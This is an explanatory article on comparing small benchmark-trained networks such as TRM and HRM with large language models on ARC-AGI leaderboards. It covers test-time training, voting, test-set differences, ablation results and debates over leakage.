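# Comparing specialist and generalist AI systems fairly on shared capability leaderboards

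## What a shared leaderboard score depends on

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a capability leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on it. Researchers use leaderboards to see which methods work, and forecasters and safety evaluators use them as a record of what AI could do at a given date. Many leaderboards accept very different kinds of systems and give each a single score, so a program built specifically for the benchmark can appear beside a general-purpose model that nobody adapted to it.

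Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, published a ranking of this mixed kind. Its subject was the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a neural network with 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, and listed its scores on the benchmark's two versions beside those of large language models. Some of the rows:

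| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) in purpose-built software | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | not given | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | not given | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |

The news site The Decoder reported the result under a headline about a tiny model beating o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline matches the table, though it dated quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released late in 2025, scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). TRM had trained on ARC-AGI puzzles for about three days on four high-end chips and can do nothing else, while the language models were given a prompt. The scores might differ because of ability, or because of how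 each system was prepared and tested.

### Specialists, generalists and the systems in between

Developers train, tune or engineer a specialist system for one benchmark or one narrow kind of task. A generalist system handles many kinds of task, and testers run it without changing it for the benchmark. TRM is clearly a specialist, while DeepSeek R1 with an ordinary prompt is close to a pure generalist.

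Many entries fall between these two ends of the scale. The entry in the top row of the table, for example, runs a general model inside software written for ARC-AGI. In another, submitted to a 2024 contest, Ekin Akyürek's team kept training a language model with 8 billion parameters on the examples in each puzzle.

A model that testers have not adapted to a benchmark may still have trained on material from it. Language models receive ARC-AGI grids as rows of digits, which ARC's own displays show as colours. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colour, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours, "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6. They took this as strong evidence that its training data included a good deal of ARC material, but could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how many points it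 added. The label "generalist" therefore describes how a model was built and tested, and does not guarantee anything about its training data.

### How an ARC-AGI task works

The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version of the benchmark in 2019. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each task opens with demonstration pairs, typically three, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule turns it into. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, the test input, by producing the whole output grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The test-taker gets two attempts at each test input, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

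Every task follows a different rule, so memorising old rules should not help much. Solving the tasks requires only elementary notions such as objects and counting, without language or facts about the world. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks in four sets:

- The public training set holds 400 easy tasks, from which a system can learn the format and the basic notions.
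- The public evaluation set holds 400 harder ones. Anyone can download them with their answers, and developers use them to check their own systems.
- The semi-private set holds 100 unpublished tasks. Commercial providers' servers see them during testing, although under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* (ARC Prize is the nonprofit that runs the benchmark) the providers agree not to keep the data.
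- The private set holds 100 tasks for contests in which entrants' code runs with no internet connection.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 have generally proved easier than the private ones. To fix this in the new version, they assigned tasks to sets according to how many human testers had solved each one, and kept average human accuracy within one percentage point across the sets.

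### What can differ between two rows

The obvious difference between TRM and a language model is their training data. TRM learned from ARC-AGI's tasks and 160 more from a related collection. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 extra versions of each example by swapping colours and rotating, reflecting or shifting the grid. A language model learns from an enormous body of text in which ARC puzzles may be common, rare or absent.

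A system can also keep learning during the test. In per-task training, or test-time training, it changes its weights using the demonstration pairs of the task it must then solve. In the 2024 contest, every leading entry that used a language model to predict grids directly worked this way. An extreme case is CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters, which Chollet and colleagues describe in their 2025 contest report. It starts each puzzle from random weights, trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, and reaches 20% on ARC-AGI-1. DeepSeek R1, which scored lower in the table above, also received the demonstration pairs in its prompt, but its weights stayed fixed.

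A score can depend heavily on the test set. On ARC Prize's 2024 public leaderboard, Akyürek's team scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set and the independent entrant Jeremy Berman scored 58.5%. On the semi-private set, Berman led 53.6% to 47.5%. Some of that reversal may be luck, since each semi-private task is worth a whole point. Still, the 15-point drop for Akyürek's team is hard to dismiss, because Ryan Greenblatt's entry scored about the same on both sets, with 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* combines results from different sets in one list and labels the set used for each. It shows TRM's 7.8% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks directly above the 2.0% that its 27-million-parameter predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, scored on semi-private tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 5.0% for the predecessor on the public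 evaluation set.

A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts. The company Poetiq wrote one that puts Gemini 3 Pro through rounds of refinement on each puzzle. It raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

Spending more per task can raise a score without any change to the harness. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at an estimated $200 a task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score can no longer be assigned to an approach alone, only to an approach with a given compute budget. They were referring to search-based systems, which can always search more if given more compute. They estimated that Greenblatt's method, which writes and tests candidate programs,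 would reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per task.

### Preparation and leaked answers

None of these differences is cheating. ARC Prize publishes the training tasks for people to train on. Inventing similar puzzles to practise on is ordinary preparation, and so is training on a test task's demonstration pairs, which are part of the question and visible to every test-taker. Training on data that resembles the test can raise a score a great deal without revealing any answers.

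A leak, by contrast, means that the system or its developer has had access to the correct output grids for the test. Whether training counts as a leak can depend on which tasks the score is based on. The team MindsAI trained its 2024 model on the public evaluation set and then competed on the private set, which is legitimate. If it had instead reported a score on the public tasks, whose answers it had trained on, that score would have been worth very little.

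Some cases are less clear-cut because a system can be prepared for a test even when the test's tasks and answers stay secret. Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks from 2020 to 2024. Each score reveals little, but over thousands of submissions a team can learn which changes help on those tasks and tune its system to them. In the Gemini 3 case, Google need not have seen any hidden task. If the hidden tasks are similar enough to the public ones, a capable model that has learned the public ones is already prepared for the test.

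### Repeated attempts and voting

Suppose a system has probability p of solving a task on one try, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has probability p = 0.3 of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once rises from 51% with k = 2 attempts, the number that ARC-AGI allows, to 97% with k = 10, even though the system itself has not changed.

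Those figures are for a single task. A benchmark score of 30% could also come from a system that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others, so more attempts would add nothing. Real systems lie between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an open coding model fixed 15.9% of the software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite with one attempt, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56%. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of fixing every problem, ten attempts would have been enough to fix 82%.

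The formula gives an upper limit on the benefit of a second attempt. On the 2024 leaderboard, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's o1-preview one attempt per test input, and it scored 18% on the semi-private set. A second independent attempt could have raised that to about 33% at best, so the missing attempt explains less than half of the gap to Berman's 53.6%.

Pass@k assumes there is a way to pick out the right answer, such as automatic tests in programming. Without such a check, a system that may submit only one answer has to choose among its own attempts. A common method is majority voting, which means producing many answers and submitting the most frequent. TRM does this over the 1,000 augmented versions of each puzzle.

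Voting can never beat pass@k on the same attempts, because the right answer can win only if at least one attempt gives it. Usually voting does much worse. On a yes-or-no question where each attempt has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, three attempts include the right answer 94% of the time, but the majority is right only 65% of the time. With p = 0.3, a majority vote over eleven attempts is right 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, states that with two possible answers, repetition favours whichever is already more likely, so voting helps when p is above one half and hurts when it is below.

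When a question has many possible answers, voting works if the right answer is the most common one. A 30% chance of being right on each attempt is enough if the errors scatter. But if one particular wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more votes push accuracy on that question towards zero, as a proof in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows. Voting suits ARC-AGI because there are astronomically many ways to get a grid wrong, so errors tend to scatter unless a system keeps inferring the same mistaken rule.

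These effects mix over a whole benchmark. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had the older model GPT-3.5 vote on high-school physics questions and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. More votes helped on questions where the right answer was the most likely one and hurt on the rest. The same pattern appears in a small example with two possible answers per question. Suppose each vote is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 40%. The system scores 70% with one vote, 72% with three, 70% again with eleven, and 60% with an unlimited number, because it then gets every question in the harder group wrong.

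*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves in general that the score at which voting levels off depends only on how often the model produces each answer. This explains why the gains from voting run out. In *Large Language Monkeys*, voting levelled off beyond several hundred samples, while the share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing. Two leaderboard rows labelled "100 samples" can therefore mean different things, depending on who or what chose the answer.

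### Three questions a score may answer

Whether it is fair to set TRM beside Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on what the reader wants to know.

Comparing how well methods learn from given data requires training them on the same data, or nearly the same. Part of Jolicoeur-Martineau's table meets that condition. TRM, its predecessor and a plain 27-million-parameter network all learned from small samples of puzzles, and they scored 44.6%, 40.3% and 21.0% respectively on ARC-AGI-1. This is decent evidence that TRM's design is good. The rows for commercial language models add almost nothing to that evidence, because those models were trained differently in nearly every respect.

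Someone else may want to know which finished system does the task best. Any legitimate preparation is fine in this case, because a person who needs puzzles solved has no reason to care how the system got good at them. The comparison still needs to use the same test tasks and the same number of submitted answers, and to show what each system costs. Comparing TRM with Gemini is reasonable under those conditions. Grok-4 in its purpose-built harness beats both.

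It is hard to tell from a leaderboard which system is most general. TRM is a recipe for building networks, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate ones for ARC-AGI, Sudoku and mazes. The variant that solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes, even when trained on them. DeepSeek R1 scored zero on both puzzles, but it is the more general system in the ordinary sense of the word, because it can write programs and answer questions about history with the same set of weights.

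Chollet built ARC-AGI with this question in mind. In 2019 he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns its prior knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks. On this view, high skill alone is little proof of intelligence. Unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill, as ARC Prize puts it, which hides how well the system generalises.

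The definition does not favour either TRM or the language models overall. TRM learned from a couple of thousand puzzles and no text, but its skill covers only one puzzle format, and the augmentations supplied it with the human knowledge that most ARC rules still hold when a puzzle is rotated or recoloured. The language models had vastly more experience, spread over vastly more kinds of task. Settling the comparison would require knowing how much of that experience resembled ARC-AGI, and for commercial models outsiders mostly have to guess.

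## How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned each test puzzle

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), TRM's predecessor, is easier to examine than a commercial model because its code is public. ARC Prize reran the model with parts changed or removed.

Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore, announced HRM in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that the network, which had 27 million parameters and had trained on about 1,000 examples, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize gives this score as 41%. The paper compared it with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both far larger models.

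The "1,000 examples" were 960 ARC-style tasks, each with several solved pairs. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) counts 1,302 demonstration pairs in the 400 public training tasks alone. Wang and colleagues also made about 1,000 altered versions of each task. Of the 960 tasks, 400 came from the public evaluation set, which they then used to measure the score.

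### From a puzzle to an answer

HRM learned from the 400 training tasks, the demonstration pairs in the 400 evaluation tasks, and 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a related collection. If an evaluation task had three demonstration pairs and one test input, the training data included the three pairs but not the test output, and the score depended only on that output.

The software then altered the tasks in the same ways TRM's software did. It made the same change to every grid in a task, so the altered task still had a consistent rule.

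A person solving an ARC puzzle looks at the demonstration pairs side by side, and a prompted language model receives them together in its prompt, but HRM never gets them together. The software splits each task into separate input-output pairs and gives the network one input grid at a time, along with a puzzle identifier. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that this identifier combines a code for the task with a code for the alteration. All pairs from the same version of a task share one identifier, and the network has to learn which transformation goes with it.

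The identifier is only a label, which the network uses to look up a row of numbers in a large table called an embedding table. Training adjusts these numbers together with the rest of the network. If a task's rule is to move every object one cell to the right, training gradually changes that task's row so that it makes the network do this.

With 960 tasks and about 1,000 versions of each, the table needs close to a million rows. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde, who developed a similar small model, objects that the advertised sizes of HRM and TRM leave out the numbers in this table. For TRM, mvakde puts the table at over 100 million numbers, compared with an advertised model size of 7 million.

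HRM revises its work before it answers. Its network has a fast module that updates at every step and a slow one that updates once every few steps. The model is named after this arrangement, which Wang and colleagues took from the brain. The modules produce a draft of the output grid and an estimate of whether to stop. If the model continues, its internal state goes through the same network again. ARC Prize calls this repetition the outer loop.

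At test time, the software makes 1,000 altered versions of the test input, each with its own identifier. HRM produces an answer for each version. The software then reverses the alterations in the answers and uses the two most common results as the two attempts that ARC-AGI allows.

### Why HRM cannot attempt a new puzzle

A trained HRM cannot take in a new puzzle's demonstration pairs. It can reach what it has learned about a particular rule only through the identifier, and a puzzle absent from training has no trained row in the table. ARC Prize calls this a major limitation. To attempt a new puzzle, the model must first be trained on that puzzle's demonstration pairs.

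This dependence was total in an experiment on TRM, which uses the same kind of identifier. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) changed only the identifiers given to a trained copy, keeping the same weights, grids and vote over 1,000 versions. The model solved 40% of the public evaluation tasks with the right identifiers, but none with a blank identifier or a random wrong one.

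They suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a small program for one task, which the shared network then runs. They had not looked inside the network to confirm this, but if it were true, one would expect a score of zero.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also state that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers. This can only mean that the two public task sets have different identifiers, because the evaluation identifiers must have been part of the training run. Otherwise, the correct ones would have worked no better than random ones. TRM's training data also included the demonstration pairs from the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, so *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), which tried to teach an already trained TRM new puzzles, could not use those tasks as new puzzles. One workaround was to hold ten of them out of training.

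HRM's developers told ARC Prize that in earlier versions they had given the network the demonstration pairs directly, and that this worked well on larger ARC-like datasets. On ARC's own small dataset, they said, identifiers did significantly better. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison. If the developers are right, their design raises the benchmark score but leaves the finished model unable to attempt any new puzzle.

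### The score on hidden tasks

Sapient might have tuned HRM to the public evaluation tasks, even without meaning to. ARC Prize therefore ran the system on semi-private tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Running time | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | 32% | 9 h 16 min | $148.50 | $1.48 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 2% | 12 h 35 min | $201 | $1.68 |

ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second score meaningful progress. It attributed the fairly high cost to HRM training and answering in a single run. That run had to include training on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs because of the identifiers.

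HRM scored 32% on the unseen ARC-AGI-1 tasks, nine points lower than on the public set. ARC Prize considered this drop on the high side of normal, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and said that a badly overfitted model might have dropped to 10% or less. Chance could also explain some of the drop, because the 95% margin of error for a score of 32% on 100 tasks is about nine points either way. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Sapient had tuned HRM to the public tasks, and the 32% score is fairly good evidence that the method works on puzzles its designers had never seen.

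The 32% score weakens the original headline claim because it is slightly below the 34.5% that Wang and colleagues quoted for o3-mini-high, although a gap that small on 100 tasks cannot show which model is better.

### Which parts produced the score

ARC Prize then looked for the source of HRM's performance by changing one component at a time, a method called ablation. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, led the work.

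The team first replaced the brain-inspired architecture with an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeping the number of parameters and the rest of the pipeline the same. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two scored the same. HRM did better with more passes, but it also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead.

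Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), a group at MIT, found much the same in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one to compensate, leaving a plain eight-layer transformer. It performed as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Their experiments were mainly on Sudoku, so they are weaker evidence about ARC.

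Wang and colleagues had instead credited HRM's hierarchical design and adaptive stopping mechanism for its lead over their own transformer baseline, which scored about half as much on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's results on the outer loop probably explain the conflict. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score, so the loop alone could produce a gap as large as the one Wang and colleagues saw.

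Most of the loop's benefit came during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes and then ran it with a single pass at test time. It still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. Letting the model stop early, instead of always making 16 passes, changed the score by only a few points.

Using 300 altered versions of each task gave nearly the same score as the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used, and using 30 came within 4% of the maximum. Training on many versions mattered more than having many votes at the end.

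In the most revealing experiment, ARC Prize removed the 400 public training tasks and the 160 ConceptARC tasks from the training data, so HRM learned only from the demonstration pairs of the 400 tasks on which it would be tested. It scored 31%, about three quarters of the full version's 41%.

HRM could store a rule learned from a test task's demonstration pairs, but it was never given the test outputs and still had to apply the rule correctly to a new grid. ARC Prize's summary attributes most of HRM's score to "memorizing solutions" to the test tasks, which is easy to misread as meaning that HRM memorised the test outputs. Elsewhere in the same analysis, ARC Prize describes the process more carefully as using training to write a program for each task into the model's weights.

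### CompressARC and training on one puzzle at a time

ARC Prize concluded that HRM is fundamentally similar to CompressARC, the 76,000-parameter system that trains from scratch on each puzzle. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) bases CompressARC on the idea that the shortest description of a puzzle is likely to contain its true rule.

For each puzzle, a new network learns to turn random noise into the complete set of grids. The test output is one of those grids, but since nobody has supplied it, the network may fill it in however it likes. Training tries to make the following sum small:

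loss = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids)

The first term measures how far the network's input has moved from pure noise, N(0, I), and so how much information it contains about this puzzle. The second measures how badly the network reproduces the grids shown in the puzzle. The network could fit these grids by storing every cell separately, but that would make the first term large. It does better by finding a pattern the grids share, which then fills in the missing answer.

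In one puzzle, light-blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 training steps, the network had learned to copy the lines but not to colour the boxes. By step 350 it was putting the right colours on the right sides, though they ran over the edges and the middle box was muddled. By step 1,500 it usually had the whole grid right.

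CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks after 2,000 steps on each puzzle, and 34.75% of the easier training tasks. Although it trained on almost no data, it benefited from a great deal of human knowledge about the benchmark. Liao and Gu built the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours rotates or recolours the answer in the same way, and they used the public training tasks to help them design its layers. When they trained a standard image network, a U-Net, under the same restriction of one puzzle at a time, it solved 0.75%.

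HRM's 31% run is not quite comparable with CompressARC's 20%, because HRM trained on 400 evaluation tasks together and could apply what it learned from one to another. A matching test would require training a separate HRM on each puzzle. ARC Prize did not have time to run this test, but guessed that the result would be close to CompressARC's, which it gave as 21%. If so, HRM's 41% would include roughly 20 points from training on the puzzle itself, 10 from the other evaluation tasks and 10 from the remaining 560 tasks.

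Later experiments on related systems make the guess plausible. When mvakde trained a small transformer on each task separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck did the same with TRM and with VARC, an 18-million-parameter network that treats the puzzles as images. They tried each system with and without earlier training on the public training tasks. The table gives their best results, together with the other scores on the public evaluation set:

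| System | One test puzzle only | Training tasks first, then one test puzzle | All test puzzles together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | – | – |
| mvakde's transformer | 20% | – | 44% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% | – |
| HRM | not run by ARC Prize | – | 31% (41% with 560 other tasks) |

Three quite different systems score about 20% when they learn from a single puzzle, but VARC shows that a higher score is possible. HRM is much more similar in design to TRM than to VARC, so I would expect it to score closer to 20% than to 35%.

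 Each of Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's figures comes from a single run, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

Joint training also appears to be the better choice for HRM itself. *How to Train Your HRM* compares ways of dividing test-time computation and finds it best to train on all the tasks together, using no more than a third of the computation to specialise the model on individual puzzles. This is useful in a contest, where the puzzles arrive as a batch, but impossible for someone who must answer each puzzle before seeing the next.

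### Is this leakage?

In a Hacker News discussion with tsoj, shawntan argued that if ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well models generalise to the evaluation tasks, models should not train on those tasks at all. shawntan also suspected that some of the evaluation had leaked into both HRM and TRM, but called this a gut feeling and pointed to no leaked answers.

ARC Prize sees no leakage, because the model never has the test pairs during training. mvakde, whose own model was also accused of "training on test", replies that the phrase means training on the test outputs. Every test-taker receives the demonstration pairs, and the point of an ARC task is to learn from them. It would be odd to let a language model learn from them in its prompt but forbid a smaller network from doing so by changing its weights.

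Readers also disagree about whether ARC Prize's rules allow per-task training. Under its testing policy, the test-taker must not know what the test will be, and some readers took this as a ban on such training. mvakde takes it to apply to the people who design a system, who should not build in knowledge of particular test tasks. ARC Prize's conduct fits that reading, since it verified HRM and has long accepted contest entries that train on each task.

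HRM's defenders have the better case on leakage. The test answers were not in the training data, and HRM still solved 32% of the hidden tasks ARC Prize tested it on.

The commentator N8 Programs raised a different objection that is harder to answer. In a post reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*, N8 Programs admired HRM's design but wrote that memorising a set of functions and recalling one by a preset identifier "seems antithetical to few-shot generalization", the ability to pick up a new rule from a few examples. N8 Programs suggested training the model first, then fitting a new identifier to each new puzzle's demonstration pairs, and thought this would probably give a similar score. The TRM results in the table come from a closely related procedure that also adjusts the network's weights. TRM scored 37.5% that way, seven points below its score with joint training, so the remedy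 looks workable but likely to lower the score.

The objection matters most when HRM appears beside a language model. OpenAI had finished training o3-mini before anyone gave it an ARC task, and the same weights could then answer other puzzles. HRM's 32% measures a training procedure that takes about nine hours to collect 100 puzzles, train on their demonstration pairs, and answer them. The resulting network can attempt only those puzzles and the others in its training data. Comparing parameter counts therefore sets a 27-million-parameter network made for a known list of puzzles against a language model that has to handle whatever it is given.

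N8 Programs goes too far in concluding that nobody should compare HRM one-to-one with large language models. Someone with a batch of puzzles and a day to solve them could sensibly ask which system gets more of them right. They would need to compare costs carefully, because HRM's $1.48 per task includes all of its training, while the price of a language model's answer covers only the computing used to produce it. But HRM's figure also spreads one training run over 100 puzzles, and a single puzzle on its own could cost far more.

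mvakde had originally published a cost per task as well, because that is how ARC Prize compares systems, but came to accept that the comparison was apples to oranges. The revised charts show the total cost of training and answering, and include only HRM, TRM and CompressARC as rivals.

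## Voting and mixed test sets in the Tiny Recursive Model's comparison

TRM appeared in October 2025, four months after HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau kept HRM's puzzle identifiers and its 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, but replaced the two four-layer modules with one two-layer network and dropped the analogy with the brain. While it works on a puzzle, the network carries along a draft answer y and a separate set of working numbers z. If x is the input grid and f is the network, one round consists of two operations:

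z ← f(x + y + z), repeated six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Three rounds make one improvement step, and TRM takes up to 16 steps. Each step sends the data through the two layers 21 times, so the step has the depth of a 42-layer network although TRM stores only two layers. When Jolicoeur-Martineau tried four layers on Sudoku with about the same total depth, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because a larger network overfits such a small training set.

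The paper's abstract rounds TRM's scores to 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and describes them as higher than those of most large language models, such as DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The examples do not include Grok 4, which scored 22 points above TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and about twice as high on ARC-AGI-2.

### Where the scores came from

Jolicoeur-Martineau writes that the ARC-AGI results are for the public evaluation set. This is true of the small networks, but the language-model scores came from elsewhere. Here is the full comparison with the test sets added:

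| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% | semi-private |
| Claude 3.7 | 28.6% | 0.7% | probably semi-private |
| o3-mini-high | 34.5% | 3.0% | semi-private |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% | probably semi-private |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% | probably semi-private |
| Grok 4 in a purpose-built harness | 79.6% | 29.4% | semi-private for ARC-AGI-2, probably also for ARC-AGI-1 |
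| Plain network, 27 million parameters | 21.0% | 0.0% | public |
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% | public |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | public |
| TRM variant, 19 million parameters | 29.6% | 2.4% | public |

Jolicoeur-Martineau copied several rows from the HRM paper, including those for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini-high. The o3-mini-high scores are identical to the semi-private scores in Chollet and colleagues' ARC-AGI-2 paper. The DeepSeek R1 scores match the semi-private results in ARC Prize's mid-2025 article *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. The purpose-built harness's 29.4% matches a semi-private score that ARC Prize lists for Jeremy Berman, whose software evolves instructions written in plain English.

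The other three rows are harder to trace. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9%, Jolicoeur-Martineau cites ARC Prize's leaderboard, which suggests that the score is from the semi-private test set. ARC Prize's mid-2025 article gives 33.0% and 3.8% for a preview version of the same model, so the version or the amount of reasoning must differ. The Claude row cannot come from the HRM paper, which reported 21.2% with a smaller reasoning allowance. The Claude and Grok 4 rows probably come from the leaderboard too.

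Because TRM's table copied existing rows, it also kept an old selection of comparison models. By mid-2025 ARC Prize had measured 60.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 58.7% for o4-mini on ARC-AGI-1, both at their high reasoning settings and for about 50 cents a task or less, and 8.6% for Claude Opus 4 on ARC-AGI-2. None of these models is in TRM's table. The word "most" is still accurate, since TRM's published scores are higher than those of 10 of the 14 systems in the article's ARC-AGI-1 list and 10 of the 11 in its ARC-AGI-2 list. But both lists include models that are easy to beat because they do no extended reasoning, such as Llama 4 Maverick.

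### A ranking that flips with the test set

Mixing the sets can change who wins. HRM is the best example, because ARC Prize also ran it on semi-private tasks:

| Comparison | HRM | o3-mini-high | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, as published | 40.3% (public) | 34.5% (semi-private) | HRM by 5.8 points |
| ARC-AGI-1, same set | 32% (semi-private) | 34.5% (semi-private) | o3-mini-high by 2.5 points |
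| ARC-AGI-2, as published | 5.0% (public) | 3.0% (semi-private) | HRM by 2 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, same set | 2% (semi-private) | 3.0% (semi-private) | o3-mini-high by 1 point |

The order reverses on both versions of the benchmark. It would be wrong to conclude that o3-mini-high is the better system, though, because 100 tasks are too few to separate scores this close. If a system's true success rate is p, its score on n tasks has a standard error, or typical distance from the true rate, of

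√(p(1 − p) / n)

HRM's score of 32% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.7 points, and o3-mini-high's is almost the same. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 6.7 points, far larger than the gap itself.

This calculation treats the two results as independent, although both systems attempted the same puzzles. Comparing them puzzle by puzzle is usually more sensitive, but it would not help much here. If o3-mini-high solved every puzzle that HRM solved, plus three more, the systems would differ on only three puzzles. When two equally good systems differ on three puzzles, the same system solves all three a quarter of the time.

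HRM's published lead of 5.8 points was hardly any firmer, with a standard error of about 5.3 points even before allowing for the easier test set. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat scores under 5% as meaningful, since a few accidental matches can produce them. Every language model in TRM's table except Grok 4 falls below that threshold. TRM's 7.8% is above it, but its 2.9-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro has a standard error of about 3 points.

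### What TRM might score on hidden tasks

The obvious next step is to replace TRM's public score with a semi-private one, as ARC Prize did for HRM, but such a score is hard to find. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues say they report state-of-the-art scores only on semi-private and private tasks, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination. They then give TRM's scores of 45% and 8% without naming a test set. This does not break their rule, because TRM did not hold the record, but readers could easily assume the scores were verified. ARC Prize also labels TRM's 7.8% "Public Train" on its community leaderboard, although Jolicoeur-Martineau measured it on the public evaluation tasks.

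ARC Prize retrained TRM from the published code and got 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2. These are probably public-set scores too, because the networks ARC Prize released had learned the public evaluation tasks, and Roye-Azar and colleagues measured 40.00% when they ran one of these networks on those tasks.

Other systems' results give only a rough idea of what TRM would score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. If its score dropped as much as HRM's did, it would fall from 44.6% to about 36%, level with o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would fall to 29% if it dropped as much as the score of Akyürek's team did in 2024, and stay near 45% if it held steady like Greenblatt's entry, so TRM could score above or below o3-mini-high.

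There is better evidence for ARC-AGI-2. Ronan McGovern entered an adapted TRM in the 2025 contest and describes the attempt in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*. The contest allowed twelve hours on four L4 chips, about one thirty-second of the computation needed to train TRM fully. McGovern therefore trained a TRM on public tasks beforehand, reaching 10% on the public evaluation set, and used the contest hours to continue training it on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs.

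The best submission scored 6.67% on the semi-private tasks, or eight puzzles out of 120. Resubmissions of the same starting network, with small changes in procedure, scored as low as 3.33%, or four puzzles. Because 6.67% was the best of several tries, it slightly overstates TRM's performance. The fall from 10% to 6.67% reflects both new tasks and much shorter training, so it doesn't measure how much harder the semi-private tasks were for TRM. The result does show that a TRM can learn puzzles its designer has never seen and score about the same as o3, which got 6.5%.

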